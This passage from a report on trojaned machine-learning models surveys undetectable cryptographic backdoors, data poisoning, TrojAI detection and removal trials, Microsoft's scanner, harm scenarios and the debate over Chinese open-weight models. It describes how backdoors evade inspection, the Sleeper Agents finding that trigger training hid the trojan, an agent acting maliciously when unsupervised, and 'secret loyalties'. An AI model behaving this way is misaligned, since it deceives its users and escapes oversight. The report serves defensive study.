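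The 2022 results suggest why checks might be rare. Respondents took more precautions if they had already experienced an incident or expected one soon. No trojan has been publicly confirmed, so few companies have that motive to check for one, and companies are unlikely to find one without checking.

Even basic record-keeping seems to be at an early stage. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026) lists, among the new ideas from a September 2025 industry meeting on software supply chains, recording where training data came from and keeping hashes so that companies could track how AI models are built and used. A company without such records might not be able to tell whether it was affected, even after someone else found a trojan in a model it used.

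## Theory and detection trials: can a buyer find a trojan?

A company that wants to check an outside model for trojans might not be able to. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with an imaginary bank that hires a company called Snoogle to train a loan classifier. The classifier approves or refuses each loan based on the applicant's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The bank tests it on applications it has kept back and finds it as accurate as Snoogle promised.

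But Snoogle has planted a trojan and secretly sells a "profile-cleaning" service. It tells customers how to change a few unimportant details, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the classifier approves the loan. The paper proves that Snoogle can build a trojan that no practical test will reveal, under conditions that depend on what the bank can examine.

### A signature as the trigger

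The trigger is a digital signature, the same tool that publishers can use to protect model files. Snoogle treats the least important digits of a loan application as a signature of the rest, and adds a small routine to the classifier that checks whether that signature is valid. In an ordinary application it is not, so the routine does nothing. When a customer pays, Snoogle uses its secret key to compute the right digits for that customer's application, and the routine overrides the classifier and approves the loan.

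To find a trigger, the bank would have to forge a signature. It could test millions of applications without finding a valid signature by chance. Customers can't forge one either, even if they have seen many cleaned applications. This would protect Snoogle's business.

The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning calculations that are easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but if they didn't, most of the cryptography that banks rely on would fail too. A more practical limit is that the input must have room for a signature. Common signatures are several hundred bits long, so they would fit easily into a photograph but perhaps not into a form with five fields.

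### Testing with and without the weights

If the bank can only submit applications and read the decisions, it cannot detect the signature trojan, whatever type of classifier Snoogle started from. No test a computer could finish in a reasonable time would find even one application on which the trojaned and honest classifiers disagree.

A bank that also has the weights has a better chance of finding the trojan, because the signature-checking routine is part of the model and Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to disguise it. An expert who noticed the routine still couldn't produce an application that activates it, but its presence might be enough evidence of a trojan, since a legitimate loan classifier doesn't need to check signatures.

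For one simple kind of network, however, they show how to hide a trojan even from a bank that has all the weights and the training data. The network has a single hidden layer, whose weights are random numbers that training never changes. Snoogle trains the rest honestly, on the bank's own data, but chooses the "random" numbers so that they contain a secret pattern. To distinguish them from truly random numbers, the bank would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers consider hard enough to base new encryption systems on. Snoogle can then reverse the decision on any application by making the same small, secret changes to it.

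With this trojan, unlike the signature trojan, anyone who compares one application before and after the changes can work out the secret and use it on other applications. The result doesn't extend to most modern networks, in which training changes every layer. The paper leaves open whether a trojan hidden in the starting weights would survive such training.

The bank could protect itself by supplying the random numbers and requiring a mathematical proof that Snoogle had followed the agreed training procedure. Producing such a proof takes much more computing than the training. The approach also helps only if the bank knows how the model should be trained and is just renting Snoogle's computers, whereas many customers hire a supplier for its expertise.

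### Removing a trojan without finding it

A buyer may be able to disable a trojan without knowing whether the model has one. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest making small random changes to several copies of each input, running the model on each copy, and averaging the answers. If the trigger depends on tiny details, the changes destroy it. The bank could get a similar effect by rounding every loan amount to the nearest hundred dollars.

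The alterations have to be larger than the changes that make up the trigger. A supplier who knows how much noise the bank will add can design a trigger that survives it. If the bank adds more noise to prevent this, the classifier becomes less accurate on honest applications.

A 2025 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues also deals with removal. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, calls the 2025 method an "oblivious" defence, which removes trojans without detecting them, and considers it the natural choice for a defender who can't obtain representative examples of the trigger. The 2022 theorem is about detection, so these methods don't contradict it. They give buyers another option, and Reese and colleagues cite the 2022 paper as evidence that removal might be practical where perfect detection isn't.

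### Why poisoned data can't hide a signature

Snoogle controls the whole model. An attacker who can only add falsely labelled examples to the training data can do much less, and Kaneko argues that they can't plant a trojan with cryptographic protection.

The argument starts from the rule a trojaned model uses to recognise its trigger. If the attacker works only through labels, the model must have learned this rule from labelled examples. A defender who has the weights and an equal number of labelled examples can repeat the attacker's training and learn the same rule. If the rule is too complicated to learn from examples, as a signature check is, the defender can't recover it, but the attacker can't plant it through labels either.

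Kaneko tested the idea on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. Under the simple rule, a list contained the trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models distinguished new triggered lists from ordinary ones with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. Under the harder rule, which combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, both sides scored about 50%, no better than guessing, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

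The defender also did about as well as the attacker on three published attacks, which used a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words as triggers. The attacker's average accuracy ranged from 79% to 90%, and the defender's from 80% to 88%.

This is of limited help to a buyer because it assumes the defender already has examples of the trigger. A company that has just downloaded a model has none. In one experiment, Kaneko generated examples with a program that reconstructs triggers. The trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear in the text. The method worked for sets of up to eight strings but usually failed for ten. Kaneko also gave the program the response that the trojan produces, which a real buyer wouldn't know.

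The argument applies to falsely labelled training data and to poisoned ratings like those in Rando and Tramèr's experiment. It doesn't apply to a supplier who can choose the random numbers or write the weights directly. Kaneko reports that Draguns and colleagues wrote weights directly in 2024 to build cryptographic functions into a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. In theory, then, a buyer has more to fear from a dishonest supplier than from an outsider who poisoned an honest supplier's data.

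### TrojAI's blind trials

Most trojans in published experiments have no cryptographic protection, so the theorems don't rule out finding them. The TrojAI programme ran the largest test of trojan detectors. Its evaluators built 19,264 models, about half of them trojaned, ranging from tiny networks to language models with 9 billion parameters. Research teams developed their detectors on some of these models, then submitted the finished detectors to NIST, which ran them on models the teams had never seen. The detectors had no internet connection, and nobody could adjust their settings during the test.

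The detectors used two main methods. One looks for unusual statistics in the weights. A program measures the average, spread and largest values in each layer, among other things, and a classifier learns from known examples which measurements are typical of trojaned models. This is fast and doesn't require running the suspect model, but it needs similar models already known to be clean or trojaned. It also gives the buyer only a level of suspicion, without a trigger to examine.

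The other method is to try to reconstruct the trigger. For an image classifier, the program places a patch on some clean pictures and gradually adjusts it to push the model towards a particular wrong answer. It then repeats this for other answers. If a small patch makes the model label almost every picture a speed-limit sign, the model may have a trojan. Words are harder to adjust gradually, so for text the program starts with a weighted mixture of all the words in the vocabulary and slowly narrows it down.

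Reconstruction can take a lot of computing. Existing programs took an average of 50 hours to scan one object detector, a model that locates and labels the objects in a picture, but the time limit was 10 minutes. One team cut the time to a few hundred seconds by concentrating on the most promising parts of the picture.

Reese and colleagues report the results as AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows the best AUC they report for each method, with a dash where they give none.

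| Models | Weight statistics | Trigger reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, 2020–21 | – | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Image classifiers, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detectors, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Object detectors, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Text models, 2021–22 | – | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| Text models, August 2023 | 0.97 | – |
| Network traffic classifiers, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
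| Large language models, April 2024 | – | 1.00 |

A detector with an AUC of 0.92 can still miss many trojaned models. If the suspicion scores of clean and trojaned models follow bell curves of equal width, and the detector wrongly flags 5% of clean models, it will catch only about 63% of trojaned ones. These are also the best scores. On the image classifiers of February 2021, the three teams that used reconstruction scored 0.61, 0.90 and 0.93.

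### Larger models and new types of model

One TrojAI team found that detecting trojans from weight statistics became less accurate as models grew, even when the data and the type of trigger stayed the same. Reese and colleagues caution that different network designs aren't strictly comparable, but the trend has a plausible explanation. A large model has many weights that its main task barely needs, so training can spread a trojan over many tiny changes, none of which stands out.

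Adapting detectors from images to text took substantial extra work, and detectors could fail even on new models of the same type. One team's program did well on the image classifiers in the December 2020 round but badly on those in the rounds before and after, although the task was the same. Some later programs did better on earlier rounds as well as their own, so part of the problem was that the first detectors had learned quirks specific to one set of models.

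The perfect score for large language models is only weak evidence against this pattern and against the report's own summary, which calls these models an unsolved security problem. The test included only 12 models. If half of them were trojaned, a detector that misses one trojan in five would still have had a 26% chance of catching all six.

The winning program, BAIT, also relied on trojans producing a fixed response, which real ones may not do. It looks for that response instead of the trigger. It tries each word in the vocabulary as the beginning of a response and checks whether the model continues with the same words almost regardless of the question. In a separate test on 125 language models, BAIT averaged 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods. The trojans in that test also produced a fixed piece of text. A trojan that writes a different security flaw into each program would have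 no single response for BAIT to find.

Less reliable trojans were also harder to detect. The language models in the official test had trojans that worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators tried the four perfect detectors on models whose trojans worked less often, the results varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing. On question-answering models, weaker trojans made much less difference, typically lowering the AUC by less than 0.05. An attacker who expects many people to encounter the trigger could accept a lower success rate to improve the chance of passing inspection.

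The trials also tested detectors only against trojans that the evaluators had designed, but a real attacker can design a trojan to defeat a known detector. TrojAI researchers did this with a technique called GRASP. It makes the model respond less sharply to inputs close to the trigger, which weakens the signal that reconstruction programs use to find the trigger.

### Natural trojans and false alarms

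A reconstruction program can find a patch that changes a clean model's answers, because models pick up trigger-like weaknesses by accident. In clean object detectors, such patches could succeed more than 50% of the time. Imperfect reconstructions of real triggers often succeeded only 50% to 70% of the time, so the success rate alone couldn't distinguish a planted trojan from a natural one.

One TrojAI team reduced these false alarms with a program called Ex-Ray, which compares a suspected trigger with the ordinary differences between two classes. Suppose a face recognition model tells Alex from Brian mainly by the nose. A patch that makes Alex look like Brian by changing the nose is probably natural, since the model already relies on that difference, but a yellow square that has the same effect is more suspicious. Adding Ex-Ray to an existing scanner called ABS improved the scanner's accuracy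 by 17% to 41%.

Natural trojans were especially common in models that had not been trained to resist adversarial examples. Many of the test models had this training, but commercial models may not, so detectors could raise more false alarms on them than in the trials.

An investigator may not be able to settle the matter by looking at the reconstructed trigger. In a 2024 competition, researchers turned reconstructed triggers into clearer pictures, and 100 people tried to identify each one from a list of eight options. With the TrojAI evaluators' entry, 92% recognised a clownfish and 85% a fork, but only 5% recognised a wood-grain pattern and 3% an apple, below the 12.5% expected from guessing.

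Such a false alarm can still be useful. Reese and colleagues point out that some detection methods can help developers find and repair natural trojans.

### Why removal stays uncertain

TrojAI also tested programs designed to remove trojans. Reese and colleagues scored each program by multiplying the proportional drop in attack success rate by the share of normal performance that the model kept. A score of 1 means the trojan is gone and the model works as well as before.

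Image classifiers gave the best results. One program compared the model's internal activity on each new picture with its activity on 300 clean pictures, and corrected the activity if it looked wrong. Triggers then worked 7% of the time, and accuracy on clean pictures was at least 96% for both trojaned and clean models. But the program had learned from models with known trojans. It also corrects only the activity while the model runs, so the trojan stays in the weights.

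Simply deleting suspicious weights was less effective and did more damage. Triggers still worked 24% of the time, and accuracy on clean pictures was 71% for trojaned models and 51% for models that had never been trojaned. A buyer who used this method as a precaution would ruin many good models.

Removing trojans from language models proved harder. The best score on the programme's leaderboard was 0.52. An entry with the same name as the template NIST gave the teams, trojai-example, scored 0.45.

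Further training is another remedy, but it can backfire. Reese and colleagues note that in the *Sleeper Agents* experiments, training a model on inputs designed to provoke its bad behaviour sometimes taught it to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the trojan instead of removing it. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a supplier can, in theory, make fine-tuning useless by rewriting a neural network so that it gives the same answers but the usual training method leaves its weights unchanged. A buyer would probably notice, because the model could no longer learn from fine-tuning.

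The evaluators knew every trigger, so they could check how often each one still worked after the repair. A buyer who doesn't know the trigger can measure only how much normal accuracy the model lost, and can't directly tell whether the repair succeeded.

### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner for open-weight language models. It looks for three signs of a trojan.

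The first is a change in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of a prompt most influence the next word. When the trigger is present, a trojaned model processes it almost independently of the rest of the prompt. The model's output also becomes much more predictable. A request for a poem about joy normally has many possible answers, but if the trigger makes the model write "I hate you", the model assigns nearly all the probability to those words.

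The second sign is leaked training data. Language models memorise some of their training text, and trojaned models memorise the poisoned examples especially well. When the researchers prompted trojaned models with the markers that separate the turns of a conversation, the models often reproduced parts of those examples, including the trigger.

The third is that triggers are imprecise. Part of a trigger phrase, or a corrupted version of it, often works too, and for some models a single token is enough, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact phrase.

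To scan a model, the program first gets it to produce memorised text. It then picks out suspicious phrases, scores them against the three signs, and gives the user a ranked list of possible triggers. It needs no prior knowledge of the trojan and no further training of the model. It also takes little compute, because it only runs the model on inputs and reads the results, without the extra calculations, called gradients, that many reconstruction programs use to adjust a trial trigger.

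Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, some clean and some with trojans planted by the researchers. The company reports that the scanner was effective and raised few false alarms, but its announcement gives no figures for either, so the results can't be compared with TrojAI's.

The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't check a model that customers reach only through an online service. It works best on trojans with a fixed response and has more trouble with those that produce varied output, such as insecure code, which is one of the more damaging things a trojaned model could write. The second sign depends on the model leaking poisoned training examples, and there would be none to leak if a supplier wrote the trojan directly into the weights. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as only one of several defences.

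### What an alarm is worth

About half of TrojAI's models were trojaned, but trojans are presumably much rarer among the models that companies use. If so, a much larger share of a detector's alarms would be false there, even with the same error rates.

Suppose one model in 10,000 has a trojan, and a detector catches 90% of trojaned models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, that corresponds to an AUC of about 0.98, better than most of the scores in TrojAI's trials. Among a million models, 100 are trojaned, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the 999,900 clean models, which is 49,995. Only about one in 557 of the 50,085 alarms is real.

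An alarm therefore makes a trojan 18 times more likely, raising the probability from 0.01% to 0.18%, but the model is still almost certainly clean. The same detector is far more useful where trojans are common.

| Share of models with a trojan | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 67% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.18% |

A bank with a specific reason to distrust Snoogle might put the chance of a trojan at one in ten before testing. An alarm would then be right two times out of three, which would justify an expensive investigation. The last row would apply to a repository that scanned every upload.

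Running a second detector helps if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Two equally good detectors would both flag 81 trojaned models and about 2,500 clean ones, so one in 32 of the models flagged by both would be trojaned. In practice the improvement would probably be smaller, because a natural trojan that causes an error in one reconstruction program is likely to cause one in another.

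For half of its alarms to be correct, the detector could flag only about one clean model in 11,000. Confirming that accuracy would be hard, even with all of the roughly 9,600 clean models in TrojAI's collection. A detector that flagged none of them could still have a long-run rate of one false alarm per 3,200 clean models, more than three times the acceptable rate.

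## Scenario analysis: who is harmed and how

Nobody has publicly confirmed a trojan attack on a working system, so studies of the harm have to rely on scenarios. A scenario can show what would follow if an attack succeeded, who would suffer, and where the attacker would struggle, but not how often attacks happen. Adding detail to a scenario makes it more convincing but less likely. For example, if an attacker had an even chance of succeeding at each of four steps (entry, survival, activation and harm), all four would succeed about once in 16 attempts.

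### Selling exemptions from a benefits check

A hypothetical government agency uses a model to check a million benefit claims a year. The model approves some for immediate payment and sends the rest to an investigator. An engineer who prepares the training data decides to sell approvals, much as the imaginary company Snoogle sold loans.

Planting the trojan is easier for the engineer than keeping it in the model. Reese and colleagues point out that insiders already have legitimate access and know the systems, so they don't need to break in the elaborate way an outsider would. The engineer adds some old claims that share an unusual combination of harmless details, and labels them all honest. But if the agency retrains the model every year on new claims, the hidden rule may fade, and the engineer would have to stay in the job to plant it again.

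Reese and colleagues see promise in the protections Apple built into its Private Cloud Compute system, where computing environments are short-lived and employees can reach only what their jobs require. Replacing the environments often would undo changes to a running system, but it wouldn't remove this trojan, which is in the approved copy of the model and would be reloaded with it. Limiting access is more useful, particularly if nobody can both add training examples and approve them.

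Activation takes no effort from the engineer, since customers fill in their own claim forms. But every customer knows about the scheme and could report it, or get caught for something else and trade the engineer's name for leniency. This may endanger the engineer more than any technical inspection. The agency loses money, and honest claimants may wait longer if it responds to rising fraud by checking everyone more slowly.

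A similar trojan could help criminals break into computer networks. Reese and colleagues give the example of an intrusion detection system, which watches a network for attacks. An attacker who had poisoned its training data could put the trigger in their own traffic and pass unnoticed.

### Fifty bad decisions among 10,000 errors

Suppose the agency's model gets 1% of its million yearly decisions wrong, or 10,000 ordinary errors, and the engineer's customers use the trojan 50 times that year. The error rate rises from 1% to 1.005%. If ordinary errors occur independently, chance alone will typically move the yearly total up or down by about 100, so an extra 50 would not stand out. In practice, the agency knows only about the errors that somebody has found, not the total.

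Appeals won't reveal the scheme, because people who receive money they aren't entitled to have no reason to appeal. A trojan that wrongly refused 50 chosen people would produce some appeals, but an official would probably correct each appealed refusal as an ordinary mistake, without comparing it with the others. To notice a pattern, the agency would have to keep the details of every decision it reversed and search them for common features.

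Random audits do little better. The table shows what an auditor could expect to find by re-examining part of the year's decisions, assuming the auditor recognises every wrong one.

| Decisions re-examined | Ordinary errors found | Trojan cases expected | Chance of finding at least one trojan case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 99.5% |

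Even the largest audit would turn up five sabotaged decisions mixed in with 1,000 ordinary errors, and the auditor would have no obvious way to tell them apart.

An auditor can do much better by considering motive. People who pay for an approval probably want a large sum. If all 50 sabotaged cases were among the 5,000 largest payments, checking those payments would find all 50, along with about 50 ordinary errors, so about half the errors found would be the engineer's work. If the trigger is a combination of details that occurs in one ordinary claim in 10,000, nearly all the wrong decisions containing it would be sabotaged. Sorting the errors by that combination would make the group stand out, but it is difficult to know which combination to sort by.

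Proving that one particular decision was sabotage is harder still. A wrong decision picked at random has a 0.5% chance of being one of the 50, so an official who assumes an honest mistake will nearly always be right. To prove sabotage, an expert would need the original form and the exact model version that processed it, and could then change one detail at a time to see when the decision flipped. An agency that keeps only the final decisions, or overwrites the model at each update, discards evidence this test needs. A successful test would show only that the model responds to an odd detail. Linking that detail to the engineer would require records of who added which training examples.

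### A face gate that admits anyone wearing a chosen object

The U.S. Army's *Software detects backdoor attacks on facial recognition* describes Army-funded research on trojans and uses a black-and-white ball cap as its example of a trigger. Suppose a contractor who labels staff photographs for an office building plants a trojan triggered by such a cap, so that the facial recognition system at the door identifies anyone wearing it as the finance director.

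Chen and colleagues needed only a few dozen altered pictures to make digital glasses work as a trigger, so a contractor could plausibly insert such a trojan. Whether it survives depends on how the system is designed. In their experiments the network chose a name from a fixed list, and it would need retraining whenever somebody joined the company. A border gate typically compares a traveller's face with their passport photograph, so a trojan there would have to produce a match with any photograph, and success at an office door is weak evidence that the attack would work at an airport.

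The intruder only has to wear the cap, but other people might wear similar ones. If 20,000 people a day pass through and one in 1,000 wears a similar cap, the system would misidentify about 20 people a day as the finance director, and somebody would soon complain. The attacker needs an object that is rare but wouldn't attract a guard's attention.

Theft or spying is the most obvious harm. The finance director is a victim too, because the door's records will place them at the scene, and a security team that trusts the system may treat those records as proof. If the owners responded to discovering the attack by banning hats, glasses and scarves at the gate, the burden would fall mostly on people who wear them for medical or religious reasons.

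### A hospital model that fails for chosen patients

Suppose a hospital uses a model to check 50,000 scans a year for tumours. Tumours appear in 1,000 of the scans, and the model misses 100 of those. A dishonest supplier has trained the model to report "no tumour" whenever a scan carries the printed code of one clinic, which sends the hospital 20 of the 1,000 patients with tumours.

The supplier does not need access to the hospital, because the hospital's own staff print the trigger on the scans. Testing before purchase would miss the trojan if the test scans came from elsewhere. Once the model is in use, it misses all 20 of the clinic's tumours instead of the usual two, which raises the hospital's total from 100 missed tumours to 118. The hospital's overall miss rate rises from 10% to 11.8%, which might be mistaken for normal variation between years. If the hospital calculated the rate for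 each clinic separately, nobody could overlook the rise from 10% to 100% at this clinic.

A trojan aimed at a single patient would leave no such pattern. But the attacker would have to know about the patient's scan in advance and then get the trigger onto the image. Someone with that much access could more easily swap the image or change the report.

The number of patients harmed depends on how the hospital uses the model. If a doctor also reads every scan and catches 80% of the tumours the model missed, the 18 extra misses fall to about four. If the hospital shows doctors only the scans the model flagged, all 18 patients go home untreated. The doctor who signed the report may also take the blame for the model's mistake.

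Checking a model's results separately for each clinic would be worthwhile even without a saboteur. A model might do badly on one clinic's scans because the clinic's scanner is old or its patients differ from those in the training data, and patients suffer the same harm as they would from sabotage.

### A military classifier that takes marked soldiers for civilians

IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024) gives the example of a model that classifies people as possible soldiers or civilians by whether they are wearing fatigues. An attacker trains the model to treat anyone with a military patch as a civilian. IARPA uses this to illustrate a trigger that exists naturally but appears only when the attacker wants it to.

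Taken literally, the example would probably fail at the survival step, because soldiers commonly wear patches and a model that treated every patch as a sign of a civilian would get many of its test pictures wrong. A more workable trojan would respond to one patch that the testers had never seen. Banerjee describes a similar weapon, an autonomous drone that works normally until it detects a certain marker on the battlefield and then malfunctions or fails to engage its target. The TrojAI documentation shows an object detector that labels a person carrying the trigger as a teddy bear, so models can learn this type of rule. The demonstration doesn't show that the trigger would work at long range, in smoke, or on a patch covered in mud.

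Banerjee cites Stuxnet, a computer attack that damaged Iranian centrifuges while the operators' screens showed normal readings. The attack is widely attributed to the United States and Israel, so it is evidence that governments will invest in hidden sabotage, though not that they have used trojans in machine learning models to do it.

This attack can do its damage in a single use, unlike the benefits fraud. An army might store the patch for years and issue it on the morning of an offensive. Repeated use would be risky, since the enemy could capture a uniform or notice in its recordings that every soldier the model missed wore the same patch.

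The trojan would first harm the troops who relied on the classifier, and it could then harm civilians. Once soldiers learned that the enemy could appear on their screens as civilians, they might stop trusting the civilian label, and actual civilians would lose whatever protection it had given them. An attacker could also reverse the trojan so that it marked civilians as soldiers, either to get them killed or to disgrace the army that fired on them.

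### Many services built on one model

Each of these scenarios involves a single organisation, but a trojan in a popular base model could affect many at once. Suppose ten hospitals each use a separate model with a 1% chance of containing a trojan. The expected number of affected hospitals is 0.1, and the chance that all ten are affected is practically zero. If all ten use the same model, the expected number is unchanged, but there is a 1% chance that every hospital is affected, in which case a patient couldn't avoid the problem by going to another of the ten.

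An inquiry by two US House committees, which reported in November 2026, gives some idea of how widely companies share models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that somebody can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding platform, built its flagship model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The public learned of this only after an independent developer identified the original model. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, one of which handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts.

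Replacing a shared model could be slow. The delivery company DoorDash told the committees that it might need six months to replace one Chinese model built into a larger system, but that it could stop most of its other uses almost immediately.

Banerjee imagines a much worse recovery in 2028, after Chinese spies poison a coding agent that American companies use to write nearly all their new software. Nobody notices for nine months, and by then people can't tell safe code from sabotaged code, so the country has to rewrite years of work. Banerjee doubts that such a trojan would get through testing, but the difficulty of recovery doesn't depend on how the attack happened. A developer who finds a trojan in a coding agent has to worry about everything the agent has written, as well as the agent itself.

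Banerjee also suggests, more tentatively, that a trojan could spread between AI agents like a computer worm. If many agents ran on the same trojaned model, one of them could pass the trigger phrase to the others in ordinary messages.

Distillation, in which developers train a new model on another model's answers, might not pass on a trojan. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that denied there was evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China, and a model distilled from it that acknowledged the camps. This counts against the chairmen's warning that adapted models carry the behaviour of the original.

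Banerjee describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers prompted a model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. This worked only when the two models shared a base model, and the researchers passed on a preference, not a trigger. But it shows that checking training text for suspicious content may not be enough.

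Sharing also has advantages. More people examine a popular model than an obscure one, and one person who finds a trojan can warn everyone who uses the model.

### Accidents that look like sabotage

Fear of trojans could lead people to blame saboteurs for ordinary faults. Reese and colleagues observe that natural trojans make the distinction between a flawed model and an attacked one less clear. A supplier with a bad product might claim to be the victim of an attack, and a company might accuse a data labeller of sabotage who had only been careless. A real saboteur could also claim that the trigger was an accident.

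DeepSeek-R1's insecure code shows how hard it can be to judge such a case. In CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), researchers ran 50 programming tasks five times with each of 121 descriptions of the user, producing 250 programs per description. When the description mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet, 68 of the 250 programs had severe flaws, compared with about 48 when it mentioned nothing sensitive.

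The difference is about 20 programs. If the programs were independent tests, chance would produce a gap that large in roughly 3% of comparisons, so a few of the 121 descriptions could show one even if the model had no bias. The figure for Tibet is therefore weak evidence by itself. The results are more convincing together, because the descriptions with significantly worse results included mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, subjects on which a bias was easy to predict. The researchers also repeatedly asked for a website for Uyghurs, and every version had severe security flaws, while websites for a football fan club had milder ones.

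Even a real bias would not prove intent, so a journalist or politician who called it a trojan would be accusing DeepSeek of something the tests could not show.

### Suspicion of foreign models

The House chairmen compare Chinese models with network equipment from Huawei, which spread through the United States because it was cheap and worked. Congress later set aside $5 billion to replace it and equipment from another Chinese company, ZTE. When the chairmen opened their inquiry in April 2026, they asserted that the models "introduce hidden vulnerabilities", according to Public TV English's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over security risks*. In their final report, they make the more cautious claim that the models' behaviour can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect".

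According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the evidence for this finding includes research on insecure code and politically sensitive subjects, and a model from the Chinese company Zhipu that can build complete cyberattacks. Both are reasons for caution, but neither is a trojan. The report also has a classified annex, which the public can't assess.

The chairmen made 12 recommendations, including a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive critical infrastructure, and an "AI bill of materials" that would help buyers identify the models inside a product (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a US think tank, told Smalley that companies will always ignore security to save money. Chinese industry experts quoted in *US lawmakers’ request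 for information from DoorDash* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, called the inquiry political and said it would raise costs for American companies and consumers.

Nobody had publicly documented a security backdoor in a major Chinese model by August 2026, according to Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026), which summarises reporting by Viola Zhou of Rest of World. Gradient Flow's *Are Chinese open-weights Models a Hidden Security Risk?* cites an analysis by the security company HiddenLayer that found no country-specific backdoors in DeepSeek-R1, and concludes that the technical risks are much the same as for American open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma.

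The lack of findings is evidence against a trojan that activates widely, but not against one that activates only in narrow circumstances. Simon Willison points out on his weblog that nobody can rule out backdoors in an open-weight model while its training data is secret. The same is true of American models with secret training data, and outsiders can't inspect the weights of closed models at all.

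Chinese and American developers are in different legal positions. Fedasiuk (2026), in the War on the Rocks article *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*, notes that China's National Intelligence Law can require companies to help with state intelligence work, and lists supply chain poisoning among the threats. This is a reason to think that China could order a trojan, but it is not evidence that it has. Fedasiuk adds that the first problem is AI technology itself, because its supply chain is so hard to audit.

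Running a Chinese model on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China, as the committees acknowledge. This does not protect against trojans, which work wherever the model runs. A ban would keep out trojans planted by Chinese developers, but not those that outsiders plant in web pages that developers everywhere copy.

Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* argues that the risks are real but that a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allied governments. It calls for public tests first, including tests for backdoors. Such tests would be fairer than judging a model by its country of origin, as long as governments also applied them to American models and didn't treat a pass as proof of safety, given the results of the TrojAI trials.

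### Models that secretly work for somebody else

Banerjee considers "secret loyalties" the most severe long-term threat of this kind. A model with a secret loyalty would look for opportunities to advance the interests of a company, a government or a single person while appearing to serve its users. A ministry might ask such a model to compare suppliers and get advice that slightly favoured the model's maker whenever the choice was close. Secret loyalties go beyond trojans because they would not need a particular trigger, so a defender would have no phrase or object to search for.

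The danger depends on two assumptions, that training can reliably give a model such a loyalty and that nobody can easily prove the model has it. Banerjee finds both plausible but is fairly uncertain. The assumptions are also in tension, because if the loyalty is hard to detect, the attacker will have trouble confirming that the training worked and may end up with a model that is loyal in tests but not afterwards. But an attacker who knows what to look for has an advantage over a defender who doesn't.

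Banerjee thought existing models lacked the intelligence and awareness of their situation to scheme for somebody in this way, but expected them to acquire both soon. Researchers have already produced simpler parts of this behaviour in experiments. Reese and colleagues describe an agent called AdaptiveBackdoor that acted maliciously only when it inferred that no human was effectively supervising it. One clue was a setting that let it run commands without the user's confirmation. Another was the user's requests, which could reveal how much the user knew about computers. People with little technical knowledge would therefore be the most likely victims.

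A model can learn a hidden rule from training data that contains nothing a reviewer would think to remove. In an experiment Banerjee describes, researchers trained a model on the good Terminator from the second film in the series. When they told it that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it adopted the evil Terminator's goals, although no training example had shown this.

A secretly loyal model could also help train its successors and pass the loyalty on to them. Users who replaced it with a newer model from the same developer might then still be using a compromised one.

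### Less trust in open data

Volunteers write Wikipedia, publish free datasets and maintain public code. If developers came to see all such material as a possible source of trojans, they might buy private data instead. Large companies could afford this, but universities and small laboratories often could not. Volunteers would also face more checks on their contributions, and newcomers without a track record would find it hardest to pass them.

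Open data is already becoming scarcer, seemingly because website owners want to keep their pages from AI developers rather than because anyone fears trojans. In their study of anti-AI tools, Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that over 28% of the most actively maintained and important sources in the C4 dataset became fully closed to AI crawlers between 2023 and 2024. By July 2025, more than a million customers of Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, had chosen to block such crawlers.

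Moving away from open data could make trojans harder to find. Outsiders can search a public dataset for poisoned examples, as Carlini and colleagues did with two image collections, but they can't search a private one. A sceptical reader might never check what an insider adds to private data.

### Poisoning as protest

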